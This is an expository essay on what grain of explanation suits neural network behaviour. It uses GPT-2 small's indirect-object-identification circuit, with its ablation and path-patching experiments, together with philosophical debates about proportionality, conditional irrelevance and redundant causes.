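# Choosing the right grain of explanation for neural network behavior

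## Levels of description and redundancy in neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. No programmer writes down the method the network ends up using, so its makers have no account of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) define the term strictly as research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output, and note that many people now use it for any study of a model's internals.

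An explanation of a neural network's behavior can describe what single neurons do, what larger groups of components do, or the procedure that all the components carry out together. Several of these descriptions can be true of the same network, so it is hard to say which one is the explanation. Philosophers of science faced the same problem with gases and brains, and some proposed criteria for choosing.

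### How a transformer predicts the next word

Most language models are transformers. Researchers have studied the insides of one of them, GPT-2 small, closely because it is tiny by present standards. Released in 2019, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector for each token that every later component reads from and adds to.

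GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens and contains 12 attention heads that work in parallel. At a given token, a head's query and key weights determine how strongly it draws on that token and each earlier one; researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens it draws on most. Its value and output weights determine what it takes from those tokens and adds to the residual stream. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "neurons" for the numbers in the middle of this operation.

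After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final token (layer normalization) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and it has a property that matters below. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits L:

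p(Mary) / p(John) = exp(L(Mary) − L(John))

### One sentence at six levels

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced how the model predicts the right name.

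The most detailed explanation lists the model's roughly 124 million weights, the input sentence, and every multiplication that leads to a higher logit for "Mary". It omits nothing, but a reader could not tell from it which numbers would have had to differ for the model to output "John". Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, would not count it as an explanation until someone displays that pattern of dependence, because he holds that the mere existence of a derivation explains nothing.

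**Neurons.** One could instead list the neurons whose activity matters. Wang and colleagues did not do this, but they did switch off whole MLPs. The model still did well when they removed any one MLP except the first, but it failed entirely when they removed all the later ones together. So the neurons collectively matter for predicting "Mary", but the study does not establish how. A list of neurons would also be hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

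A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents one property of the input. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to GPT-2 small on this task. Wang and colleagues did not use such a dictionary, but they isolated two signals that are in effect features. The "position signal" carries the position of the first "John", and the "token signal" carries the name itself. Both help steer the model away from "John", but the position signal has a stronger effect.

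A **circuit** is a subset of components and connections that produces a behavior. The circuit Wang and colleagues describe has 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads detect this too, through a different mechanism that relies on previous token heads. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the name mover heads, causing them to attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Negative name mover heads lower the score of "Mary". The last class, the backup name movers, normally contributes little to copying the name.

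**Algorithm.** The same study describes the procedure without mentioning any component: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

Finally, at the **task level**, one can say only that the model completes the sentence with the indirect object, and that it would do so because training rewarded it for predicting the next token of human text.

### Interventions, ablation and patching

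Watching a network run shows which activity accompanies which output, but an experimenter has to change the activity to show that it contributes to the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defines an intervention as an unconfounded manipulation of the cause that changes the effect, if at all, only through that cause. Such interventions are rarely possible in brains. In a neural network, the experimenter can overwrite any number and run the rest of the computation as before.

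Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The average still indicates that the head is passing on a name, but no longer indicates which one.

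Patching replaces part of a model's activity with activity from a different input. These researchers introduced a variant, path patching, in which the replacement travels only along chosen routes, such as directly to the logits without passing through other heads. The model processes the Mary sentence, but one head's contribution comes from a sentence with three random names. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that route mattered. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head within it), sharply reduced Mary's lead, while patching the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, increased it.

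People tend to read too much into ablation results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a result supports a claim about how a particular edit changes a particular measure on the prompts tested, but does not show that the researcher has found the only place the behavior comes from. Knowing that a component matters also does not establish what it does, a distinction that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. For example, a GPT-5 answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) says that the S-inhibition heads suppress John's logit at the final position, whereas in Wang and colleagues' account they change the output by redirecting the attention of the name movers. Ablating the heads would reduce Mary's lead under either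 account. Path patching distinguishes the two because the large effect appears on the route into the name movers' queries.

### Why Mary, and why this confident

An explanation needs to state what is being explained (the explanandum) and what the alternatives are. "Why did the model output Mary?" could mean why it output Mary rather than John, or why it gave Mary this probability rather than a higher one, and the answers involve different parts of the network.

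Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the other name across 100,000 sentences. By the formula above, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name was the more probable of the two 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, with much of the rest going to tokens that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a lower score of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the task, probably because its measure requires the correct name to beat every other word in the vocabulary, not just "John".

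Some components affect the probability of a name but have almost no effect on which name the model prefers. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the final MLP of GPT-2 small and several larger models. These neurons write large values into a few directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on any logit. But they lengthen the residual vector, which makes layer normalization scale the whole vector down and shrinks all the logits together. If every logit halved, Mary's lead would fall from 3.56 to 1.78 and the odds from about 35 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but the model would still prefer "Mary". The measurements come from ordinary web text rather than Mary sentences, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter. An entropy neuron can therefore help explain why the model gave "Mary" 49% without helping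 to explain why it preferred "Mary" to "John". The negative name movers belong in both explanations because they lower Mary's score in particular. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes.

The 26-head circuit does not explain why the model predicts a name at all, when "the" or "his" would also be grammatical. Mean ablation preserved the model's tendency to predict a name, and the logit difference compares only the two names. The experimenters determined what the circuit would explain when they chose the measure and the comparison sentences.

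Philosophers who write about mechanisms make the same point more generally. Craver, in *Levels*, argues that something counts as a part of a mechanism only relative to the phenomenon it helps to produce, so a list of parts has no meaning until someone specifies that phenomenon. The level of detail needed also depends on what is being explained. Saying that a rock hit a window hard is enough to explain why the window shattered, but explaining the exact pattern of the cracks requires far more detail about the rock and the glass.

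### What "level" means

People who argue about the right level of explanation are often making two different comparisons at once.

The same cause can be described coarsely or finely. At the word "to", head 9.9 adds a particular vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream. More coarsely, it adds a vector that favors "Mary", a description that many different vectors fit. Woodward uses the temperature of a gas as an example in *Downward Causation and Levels*. Many arrangements of molecules realize the same temperature, and once the temperature is given, it makes almost no difference to the pressure which of those arrangements the gas is in. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance, meaning that once the coarse variable is fixed, further changes in the fine detail do not alter the effect.

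The other comparison is between black-box accounts, which connect inputs to outputs without describing what happens in between, and accounts that do describe it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, reports that the "new mechanists", a school in the philosophy of biology, regard black-box accounts as unexplanatory because they leave out the internal workings. For example, a clinical trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without showing how.

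An account can be coarse or fine on either side of this divide, as the Mary sentence shows.

| | Black box | Opened up |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse** | When one of two names recurs, the model outputs the other | The model finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the rest |
| **Fine** | A table with the probability of every token after every test sentence | The activity of every component at every token of the sentence |

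It is easy to mistake reasons for showing a network's intermediate steps for reasons to describe it in fine detail. Someone may prefer the circuit to the bare task description because it reveals intermediate steps, but the three-step algorithm reveals steps too. Looking inside a network also does not always mean going down to smaller parts and keeping every detail found there. Woodward points out that whether one thing is part of another and whether its details matter are separate questions. Electrons and atomic nuclei are both parts of molecules, but chemists need to know a good deal about how the electrons behave, while they can replace most of what goes on inside the nucleus with its mass and charge.

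Interpretability researchers often borrow a third scheme, from the vision scientist David Marr. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds decimal digits from right to left, carrying when needed. At the implementation level, gears or a chip carry out these steps. In the Mary example, the three levels correspond to the task, the three-step procedure and the heads.

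Marr's scheme involves both comparisons. Going from computation to algorithm mainly opens the box by adding the steps between input and output. Going from algorithm to implementation mainly refines the description by specifying what in this particular machine carries out each step. The fit is loose, because Marr's computational level also asks why the system should compute this function in its surroundings, and neither opening the box nor refining the description would answer that. Craver adds that Marr's levels are not levels of parts and wholes, because carrying digits is not a component located inside addition. Bechtel and Shagrir, in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, treat the levels as three perspectives on one mechanism, each contributing something the others lack. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, had instead found the threefold division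 promising but misleading.

### Many internals, one behavior

The same behavior can correspond to more than one internal arrangement, which makes it harder to choose a grain of explanation. This can happen in three ways that call for different responses.

A single network can contain redundant parts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, Mary's lead over the other name in the model's output dropped by only 5%, because backup name movers took over. Redundancy makes ablation misleading, since a part can be fully responsible for an effect on an ordinary run and still appear dispensable when an experimenter removes it. The remedy is to run more experiments on the same network, removing parts in combination.

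Different networks can also do the same thing by different means. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small transformers on a symbolic version of the task, with six names, two marker tokens and no English. A model with one attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in a single layer, accuracy was perfect. The output of one head points roughly in the direction of the two names added together, and the output of the other roughly in the direction of the correct name minus the wrong one. The model adds the outputs, and the wrong name cancels:

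(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

Adhikari notes that the division of labor is not quite this clean, but nothing in it resembles GPT-2's chain of duplicate detection, inhibition and copying. Philosophers call the production of the same behavior by different mechanisms multiple realizability, and they dispute whether it favors coarse explanations. The two circuit descriptions are compatible because each is true of its own network. The networks behave alike only when their behavior is described coarsely, as "outputs the name that occurs once", since the small model cannot read a sentence.

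Lastly, different analyses of one network can pass the same tests, and these explanations do compete. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. Run on its own, the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while the larger one missed it by 0.46. A researcher who tested only for faithfulness, the match with the whole model's performance, would have had no reason to prefer the larger circuit. Knocking out whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was missing something, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging knockouts, both circuits departed from the model to a similar degree. Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot tell apart. They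 compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. When the evidence cannot separate the hypotheses, the explanation is called non-identifiable. A new kind of test may distinguish between the explanations, but such a test may not exist.

### The explanatory object as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues observe that researchers usually begin with a favorite object (the neuron, the feature, the head, the circuit) and, when their method returns something interesting, assume that the behavior is organized at that level. They propose treating the object as a hypothesis. The evidence they review doesn't favor or rule out small units in general. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read information about a task from the population of neurons after excluding every individually selective one. But in some image models, changing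 single interpretable units does change what the model does.

Their principle implies that researchers should specify the explanandum precisely enough to show what kind of organization an explanation has to capture, and should look for evidence at neighboring levels. For example, researchers who find a selective neuron should ask whether the population can do the job without it. If they find a pattern across a population, they should check whether a few neurons would suffice. Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of attention heads partly because they investigated attention heads. In their own test, performance on the task collapsed without the later MLPs, which is evidence from a neighboring level that attention heads alone do not fully explain how the model does the task.

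Evidence of this kind can rule out false or incomplete descriptions, but it is not enough to choose between two true ones, and a perfected version of the circuit and the three-step algorithm could both be true of GPT-2 small. Woodward proposes that true causal claims can still differ in how well they explain, and the literature offers three criteria for comparing them. Proportionality is the degree to which a causal claim captures the conditions under which the effect varies. A proportional claim includes the detail that makes a difference and, on some versions, leaves out detail that doesn't. Stability is the degree to which a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Specificity is either how finely changes in the cause control the effect or how closely one cause is tied to one effect, depending on the author. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality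 and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, describes how philosophers have used specificity and proportionality to defend higher-level explanations. Philosophers developed these criteria mostly on examples where everyone already agreed on the causes. It is an open question whether researchers can use them to choose between descriptions of a neural network while still working out which descriptions are true.

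## The argument over proportionality

Philosophers first used multiple realizability to argue for coarse explanations. In Hilary Putnam's example, a square peg will not fit into a round hole. The shapes of the peg and the hole explain this, and a description of every particle in them seems to explain it too. Putnam thought the shapes explained it far better, because the same explanation covers any rigid peg and hole of the same shapes and sizes, whereas the particle description in practice applies only to this pair.

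Jerry Fodor used a similar argument against reduction, the project of translating the laws of sciences such as psychology into the laws of physics. *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross 2020) illustrates it with the law that smoking causes lung cancer. To reduce this law, a chemist would need a chemical description that fits all smoking. But cigarettes differ in the carcinogens they contain, so the chemist can offer only a list of substances with little in common, and loses the single pattern that covers all smokers. Fodor accepted that each act of smoking is a chemical process, but he denied that the kinds in one science correspond to the kinds in the other.

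Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the level of an explanation is a matter of taste. A coarse explanation covers more cases, a fine one gives more detail about each, and scientists want different things at different times. A smoker may not care which molecule did the damage, but the molecule still explains the cancer. Ross points out that Sober is less neutral than this sounds, because Sober also holds that extra low-level detail never makes an explanation worse and that only physics could in principle explain any single event completely.

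Ross objects that Sober is explaining the wrong thing. Sober asks why one smoker fell ill, whereas Putnam and Fodor were writing about kinds of event. If the question is why lung cancer occurs in a population, a single carcinogen accounts only for the cases it caused, while smoking accounts for most cases. In Ross's terms, smoking has causal control of broader scope. The molecular explanation therefore covers too few cases, whereas Sober thought it could at worst give people more detail than they wanted. Once someone has chosen the outcome to explain, which cause has the broader scope is a matter of fact.

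Ross argues from biology that listing every carcinogen, as a reductionist might, fails as an explanation. Somewhere between 75 and 300 different gene mutations can each cause retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, but nobody explains the disease by listing them. The list wouldn't explain why such different mutations have the same result. Biologists look for the point where the causes converge, which here is the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina. This point is at the level of cells, above genes and below the patient, but in other diseases the causes converge at higher or lower levels. Ross therefore rejects both reductionism and Fodor's strong autonomy for the higher levels.

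The circuit in GPT-2 small has a similar structure, since its two kinds of detector for the repeated name both act through the S-inhibition heads. Naming whichever detector contributed most could explain a single run, but to explain the behavior over 100,000 sentences, it is better to cite the signal that both kinds of detector contribute to.

Broad scope isn't enough to make an explanation good, though. "Smoking or asbestos exposure" has broader scope than "smoking", but hardly anyone would prefer it as an explanation. Ross excludes such lists for other reasons and also appeals to proportionality, so the argument depends heavily on whether anyone can define proportionality precisely.

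### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 as the idea that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. His example is a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was red, or because it was scarlet?

Yablo's definition, which Fang and Zhang set out in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, uses a relation called screening off. A general property screens off a more specific one if the effect would still have occurred with the general property but without the specific one. A proportional cause meets two conditions:

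- The effect *requires* the cause: no more general property screens it off.
- The cause is *enough* for the effect: it screens off every more specific version of itself.

Sophie's pecking does not require scarlet, because she would also have pecked at another shade of red, such as crimson. It does require red, because if the target had been brightly colored but not red, it might have been green, and she would not have pecked. Red is also enough, since every shade of red makes her peck. So red is proportional and scarlet is too specific.

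Yablo concluded that the scarlet color did not cause the pecking. Woodward counts it as a cause because, on his interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and swapping the scarlet target for a blue one would stop Sophie from pecking. He objects only that citing scarlet makes a poorer explanation, since a reader would not learn that Sophie would peck at crimson too.

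Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, restated proportionality as a condition on variables, which philosophers now call (P). Causal claims can satisfy (P) to different degrees. Ideally, a claim (a) accurately conveys when each alternative state of the effect will occur, and (b) conveys nothing else, so that every alternative state of the cause goes with a change in the effect. The move to variables suits neural networks because a component's activity can take many values and is rarely just present or absent.

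### Scarlet against cyan

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) agrees that coarse explanations are sometimes better but argues that proportionality cannot explain why. Franklin-Hall objects that interventionists let almost anything with at least two values count as a variable.

"The scarlet target caused the pecking" is incomplete without a stated alternative to scarlet. Most writers tacitly assume "not scarlet", and the fine explanation then fails, because crimson is not scarlet and Sophie pecks at crimson. Franklin-Hall instead uses one other specific color, cyan. Changing scarlet to cyan changes pecking to not pecking, and each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. The variable *scarlet or cyan* therefore satisfies (P) as fully as *red or not red* does, so (P) is no reason to prefer the coarser one. The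 same can be done for any event that depends on something. Pairing the exact state of the world that led to the event with any other exact state that would have led to a different outcome gives a very fine variable that satisfies (P).

In a single patching experiment, the experimenter replaces the 768 numbers that head 9.9 produces on the Mary sentence with the 768 it produces on another sentence, and Mary's lead over John shrinks. This links two vectors, each as specific as a shade like scarlet or cyan, to two outcomes. It doesn't justify the coarser description "a vector that favors Mary". The experimenter would have to try many other vectors to support that.

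One could repair (P) by requiring the values of the cause to be exhaustive, meaning that they cover every way in which the effect or its alternative might come about. *Scarlet or cyan* then ranks below *red or not red*, which also covers crimson, green and purple. But suppose Sophie also pecks when someone feeds her, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. The most exhaustive variable then has the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". It still lines up one to one with pecking, so it ranks above *red or not red*.

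Franklin-Hall regards this as absurd and gives an example from ecology. Ecologists explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. If exhaustiveness were also required, they would have to cite a single factor with the value "foxes or a flood or hunters or rabbit influenza or an earthquake". Scientists don't explain things this way, and they would learn very little from such an explanation about what happened to the rabbits.

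The next repair is to balance exhaustiveness against stability. Here, a causal relationship is more stable when it needs fewer background conditions. Red makes Sophie peck only if there is light and the nerves from her eyes are intact. The long disjunction needs those conditions and also the separate conditions for food, tickling and stimulation, so it is less stable than red. Perhaps the best balance is in the middle, at red.

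It does not, because one can build the background conditions into the variable. The first value could be "a red target with light and intact nerves, or tickling with whatever tickling needs, and so on", and the second could be every other circumstance. This variable is exhaustive, and it is perfectly stable because it leaves nothing in the background, so there is nothing to trade off.

| Values of the cause variable | One to one with pecking | Covers every color | Covers other causes of pecking | Needs no background conditions |
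|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet / cyan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Red / not red | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation / none of these | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any complete set of conditions for pecking / any other circumstances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The explanation in the last row is like the one in Molière's joke, where a doctor says opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue". The equivalent for GPT-2 would be to say that the network produced "Mary" because it was in one of the states that lead to "Mary".

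Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some further limit on variables and considers two. A metaphysical limit would allow only "natural" properties in explanations. A practical limit, proposed by John Campbell, would favor variables that people can manipulate. This favors psychology, because it is easier to change someone's behavior by talking to them than by operating on their neurons. Franklin-Hall finds the metaphysical limit mysterious and objects that Campbell's would make the right level of explanation depend on the tools available at the time. Campbell's limit would also do little to support coarse explanations of neural networks, because an experimenter can overwrite any single number in a network.

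### Woodward's reply

Woodward accepts that *scarlet or cyan* defeats (P), and he also accepts a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y depends on X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. Clause (b) counts against this relationship because two states of the cause give the same state of the effect, but there is nothing wrong with it as an explanation.

His replacement, (P\*), has no one-to-one requirement. It applies when several causal claims use different variables to explain the same effect and all pass the minimal interventionist test. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claim that more fully represents the dependencies that hold for that effect. A claim can fall short by implying a dependency that does not exist or by omitting one that does. *Scarlet or cyan* leaves out how Sophie responds to crimson, green and every other color, so the claim that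 uses red is preferable.

Woodward replies that the disjunction confuses variables with the values of variables. A variable cannot take two values at once. A target cannot be both scarlet and crimson, so these can be values of one variable, the target's color. But an experimenter can show Sophie a red target and tickle her at the same time, or do either without the other. Color and tickling are therefore distinct variables, and a good representation has a separate arrow from each of them to pecking. A model with one disjunctive variable cannot represent the fact that if Sophie is blindfolded, a red target no longer makes her peck but tickling still does. So (P\*) favors several variables over the disjunction.

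He also restricts (P\*) to explanations that someone can produce. The behavior of the stock market may follow from fundamental physics, but nobody can write down the derivation, so it doesn't count as a competing explanation. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, but in the 1950s he still had no explanation of superconductivity and said that he did not understand it.

Finally, (P\*) is relative to what is being explained. Explaining the pressure of a dilute gas doesn't require quantum mechanics, but explaining its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by a degree, does. A closer parallel is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of biological neurons, which explains when a neuron fires and the shape of its electrical pulse without describing the molecular mechanisms that open and close the channels in the cell's membrane. Explaining those mechanisms requires a different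 model.

### How far the reply succeeds

Requiring each variable to be exhaustive rules out *scarlet or cyan* as the variable for color, because it omits colors such as crimson and green. The reply to the disjunction, which is to use separate variables, is more contested, because Franklin-Hall had considered and rejected it in a footnote. If the whole set of variables has to be exhaustive, rather than each variable, then *scarlet or cyan* could return as the variable for color, with other variables covering the colors it omits. But Woodward's own rule blocks this, because a target cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, and values that exclude each other in this way belong to one variable.

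Franklin-Hall also objects that an explanation with many variables will always do better if it describes the mechanism down to the lowest level. Woodward does not really dispute this for an imaginary scientist without limits. He argues that the coarse explanation is often no worse than the fine one, and that nobody needs to show it is better.

He still needs a way to tell variables apart. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that he separates causes when they act along distinct pathways, which requires precise criteria for what counts as one pathway. The gap is obvious in neural networks, where an experimenter can set each neuron independently of the others. By the test that separates color from tickling, each neuron is therefore a separate variable. The name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 would also be three variables, and treating them as one class loses information about what happens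 when one of them fails.

To justify lumping heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, a researcher would have to show that it makes no difference which head supplies the signal as long as the total stays the same. Shifting part of the signal from one head to another would test this. The condition is likely to hold for the direct effect on the logits, because the heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. It is less likely to hold for effects that pass through other heads, because the other attention heads in layer 10 can read what heads 9.6 and 9.9 write to the stream but not what head 10.0 writes.

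The restriction to explanations that people can produce is also weaker here than in physics. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports critics' observation that fundamental physics would satisfy Woodward's revised criterion best, and his answer that such explanations are never available in practice. The lowest-level description of GPT-2 small, however, is a file that an ordinary laptop can run, so anyone can find out what the model would do under any particular change. Still, each run answers only one such question, and the file does not display the pattern of dependence that Woodward asks for. The description therefore falls somewhere between his cases, though it is far more usable than a hypothetical derivation of stock prices from particle physics.

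### Permission to be coarse

(P\*) permits coarse descriptions but does not require them. A lamp might have a ten-position dial that leaves it off at positions 1 to 5 and turns it on at 6 to 10. One could describe the cause with two values, "low" and "high", or keep all ten and add a table of what each does. Under the old clause (b), the ten-value description was defective because turning the dial from 7 to 8 does not affect the lamp. Under (P\*), the two descriptions are equally good because both represent exactly how the lamp depends on the dial. Woodward makes the same point with a variable that has a value for every shade of color and a rule that assigns pecking to all the reds. This is just as proportional as "red", though he grants that it is less economical.

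Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, gives an example in which the finer variable is actually preferable. A hook can hold 20 pounds, and a picture that weighs 32 pounds falls. Yablo would say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock divides the explanation into what happened and how the effect depends on the cause:

W = 32  
F = g(W), where g(W) = 1 if W is greater than 20 and 0 otherwise  
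F = 1, meaning that the picture falls

Including the exact weight is not a problem, because the function g already shows that only the 20-pound threshold matters. Yablo's version has to use a single description both to identify the cause and to show which differences in weight matter. Hitchcock prefers W because the same number also helps to explain other things, such as what the picture costs to ship and whether its owner can lift it, while "more than 20 pounds" is useful only for this hook.

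In his reply to Hitchcock, Woodward accepts all this and draws the general lesson that a model covering several effects may need a finer cause than any one of them would. Suppose the owner can lift up to 50 pounds. Knowing that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds is enough to explain why it fell, but not whether the owner can lift it.

So a researcher can cite (P\*) to defend a coarse account of a network against the charge that it leaves something out, but only if the omitted details make no difference. (P\*) does not show that the coarse account is better than an equally complete finer one.

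### Why many realizers are not enough

This last requirement is conditional irrelevance. In Woodward's full definition, the fine details and the coarse variable must also each matter to the effect when considered alone. He stresses that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability:

- Under multiple realizability, at least two different fine states realize the same coarse state.
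- Under conditional irrelevance, *every* fine state that realizes the coarse state has the same consequence for the effect in question.

Suppose three patterns of activity in a network all count as "the network has registered that John is repeated". Two of them lead to "Mary" and the third leads to "the". The coarse state has several realizers, but predicting the network's output also requires knowing which pattern is present. Discovering more realizers would not help, and might add more exceptions.

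The fact that different internals can produce the same behavior does not establish that the algorithm they share is self-sufficient, so it does not show that the algorithm is the proper level of explanation or that the components can be ignored. To show that the algorithm is self-sufficient, researchers have to hold its state fixed, vary the details underneath, and find that the output stays the same.

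Once the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" is fixed at GPT-2's final step, every other fact about the network is conditionally irrelevant to the odds between the two names. Other facts still affect the probability of "Mary", because it also depends on the logits of all the other words. With the average difference of 3.56, "Mary" could have a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, or "Mary" 10% and "John" 0.28%. The irrelevance is exact here because it follows from arithmetic. For variables deeper inside the network, only experiments can show whether the details matter.

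Strict conditional irrelevance is rare, as Woodward admits. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that even in Sophie's case, some microscopic ways of presenting a red target would eject a particle with enough momentum to kill her before she could peck. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions, in which the details are irrelevant for almost all fine states, or for all those within some normal range. How much loss people tolerate is partly an empirical question about human judgment. The choice of range matters a great deal in a network, because an experimenter can insert activity that no sentence would produce. A coarse description may hold for every vector that real text produces but fail for inserted ones.

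Irrelevance can also be partial in the sense that some details matter and others don't. *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (Robertson 2021) builds an account of partial autonomy on Woodward's idea. Woodward thinks neurobiological facts probably matter to many psychological phenomena, even given the psychological facts. In such cases the best explanation mixes levels. An account of GPT-2 could likewise describe the detection of the repeated name as a step in an algorithm and still have to name particular heads to explain why the model sometimes gets a sentence wrong.

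### The coarsest description with definite effects

Fang and Zhang think that proportionality does give a positive reason to be coarse. They start with a space of possible fine-grained states, such as all the hues a target could have, and assume that setting the target to any particular hue gives a definite probability of pecking. They then group the states by their effects. Two states x₁ and x₂ belong together if and only if

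p(Y = y | do(x₁)) = p(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y of the effect,

where do(x) stands for an intervention that puts the system in state x. The result is the coarsest variable with determinate effects, meaning that it does not matter which fine state an intervention happens to produce. For Sophie this is *red or not red*. "Not scarlet" is too coarse, because it covers both crimson, which makes her peck, and cyan, which does not.

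They prefer this variable because it gives a strictly more informative causal claim. If *red or not red* is a determinate cause of pecking, then so is *scarlet or cyan*, and so is any other pair of a specific red and a specific non-red. The reverse does not follow, since someone who knows only about scarlet and cyan cannot work out what crimson does.

The apparent conflict with Woodward's mere permission arises because the two sides are comparing different things. Fang and Zhang compare bare statements that one variable causes another. Hitchcock's explanation of the falling picture also includes the function from weights to outcomes, and with that function, the fine variable is no less informative than the coarse one. Fang and Zhang say that their result covers common types of causal statement and may not apply to more complex explanations.

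They also see no problem in calling Franklin-Hall's disjunction, "red or tickled", more proportional than "red" if tickling is among the possibilities under consideration. They think it sounds wrong only because the story tacitly limits the possibilities to colors. That is consistent, but it makes proportionality depend heavily on which possibilities we choose to consider. Other examples are harder to accept. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, and "he drank some poison" is more general without being a better explanation. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* lists McDonnell among several philosophers who have objected to such spurious generality.

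The definition runs into a further difficulty with networks. If the effect is which of the two names gets the higher score, and the fine states are all the vectors that could appear in the residual stream at some layer, then the coarsest variable with determinate effects has two values, "vectors that lead to Mary" and "vectors that lead to John". Like the dormitive virtue, these values only name the effect they are meant to explain. In Sophie's case the grouping is informative because it coincides with redness, a property people can recognize without watching her peck. A researcher who groups vectors by their effects still has to find an independent description of what each group's members share, and there may not be one. If the effect is instead the exact probability of "Mary", almost any change to the vector would alter it slightly, so very few vectors would belong together.

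### Redundant causes

Yablo noticed another weakness, which McDonnell pressed in 2017. Proportionality works badly when a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives a version in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a window, and Billy would have thrown one if she had not. Suzy's throw plainly caused the damage, but it is not proportional to the effect because the window shatters whether or not she throws. An accurate equation links both her throwing and her not throwing to a shattered window, so her throw makes no difference. Her throw would matter if the equation linked her not throwing to an intact window, but that equation is false. Fang and Zhang's method would have the same problem, because it would group throwing and not throwing together.

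Backup name mover heads in GPT-2 are like Billy, whose rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed. They take over when the name movers fail, so a variable for whether the name movers are working makes little difference to the output, even though the name movers do the copying on an ordinary run. The natural remedy is to add a variable for the backups and study the two variables in combination. In his reply to Hitchcock, Woodward suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables rather than to single pairs of cause and effect. He is thinking of families such as temperature, pressure and volume, but redundancy is another reason to do it.

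The remedy works only if researchers know that the backups exist. Woodward treats omitting a variable and choosing the wrong grain as different failings, but admits that the line between them is somewhat arbitrary. So an account of a network can describe each component it mentions at the right grain and still omit the component that would take over if one of them failed.

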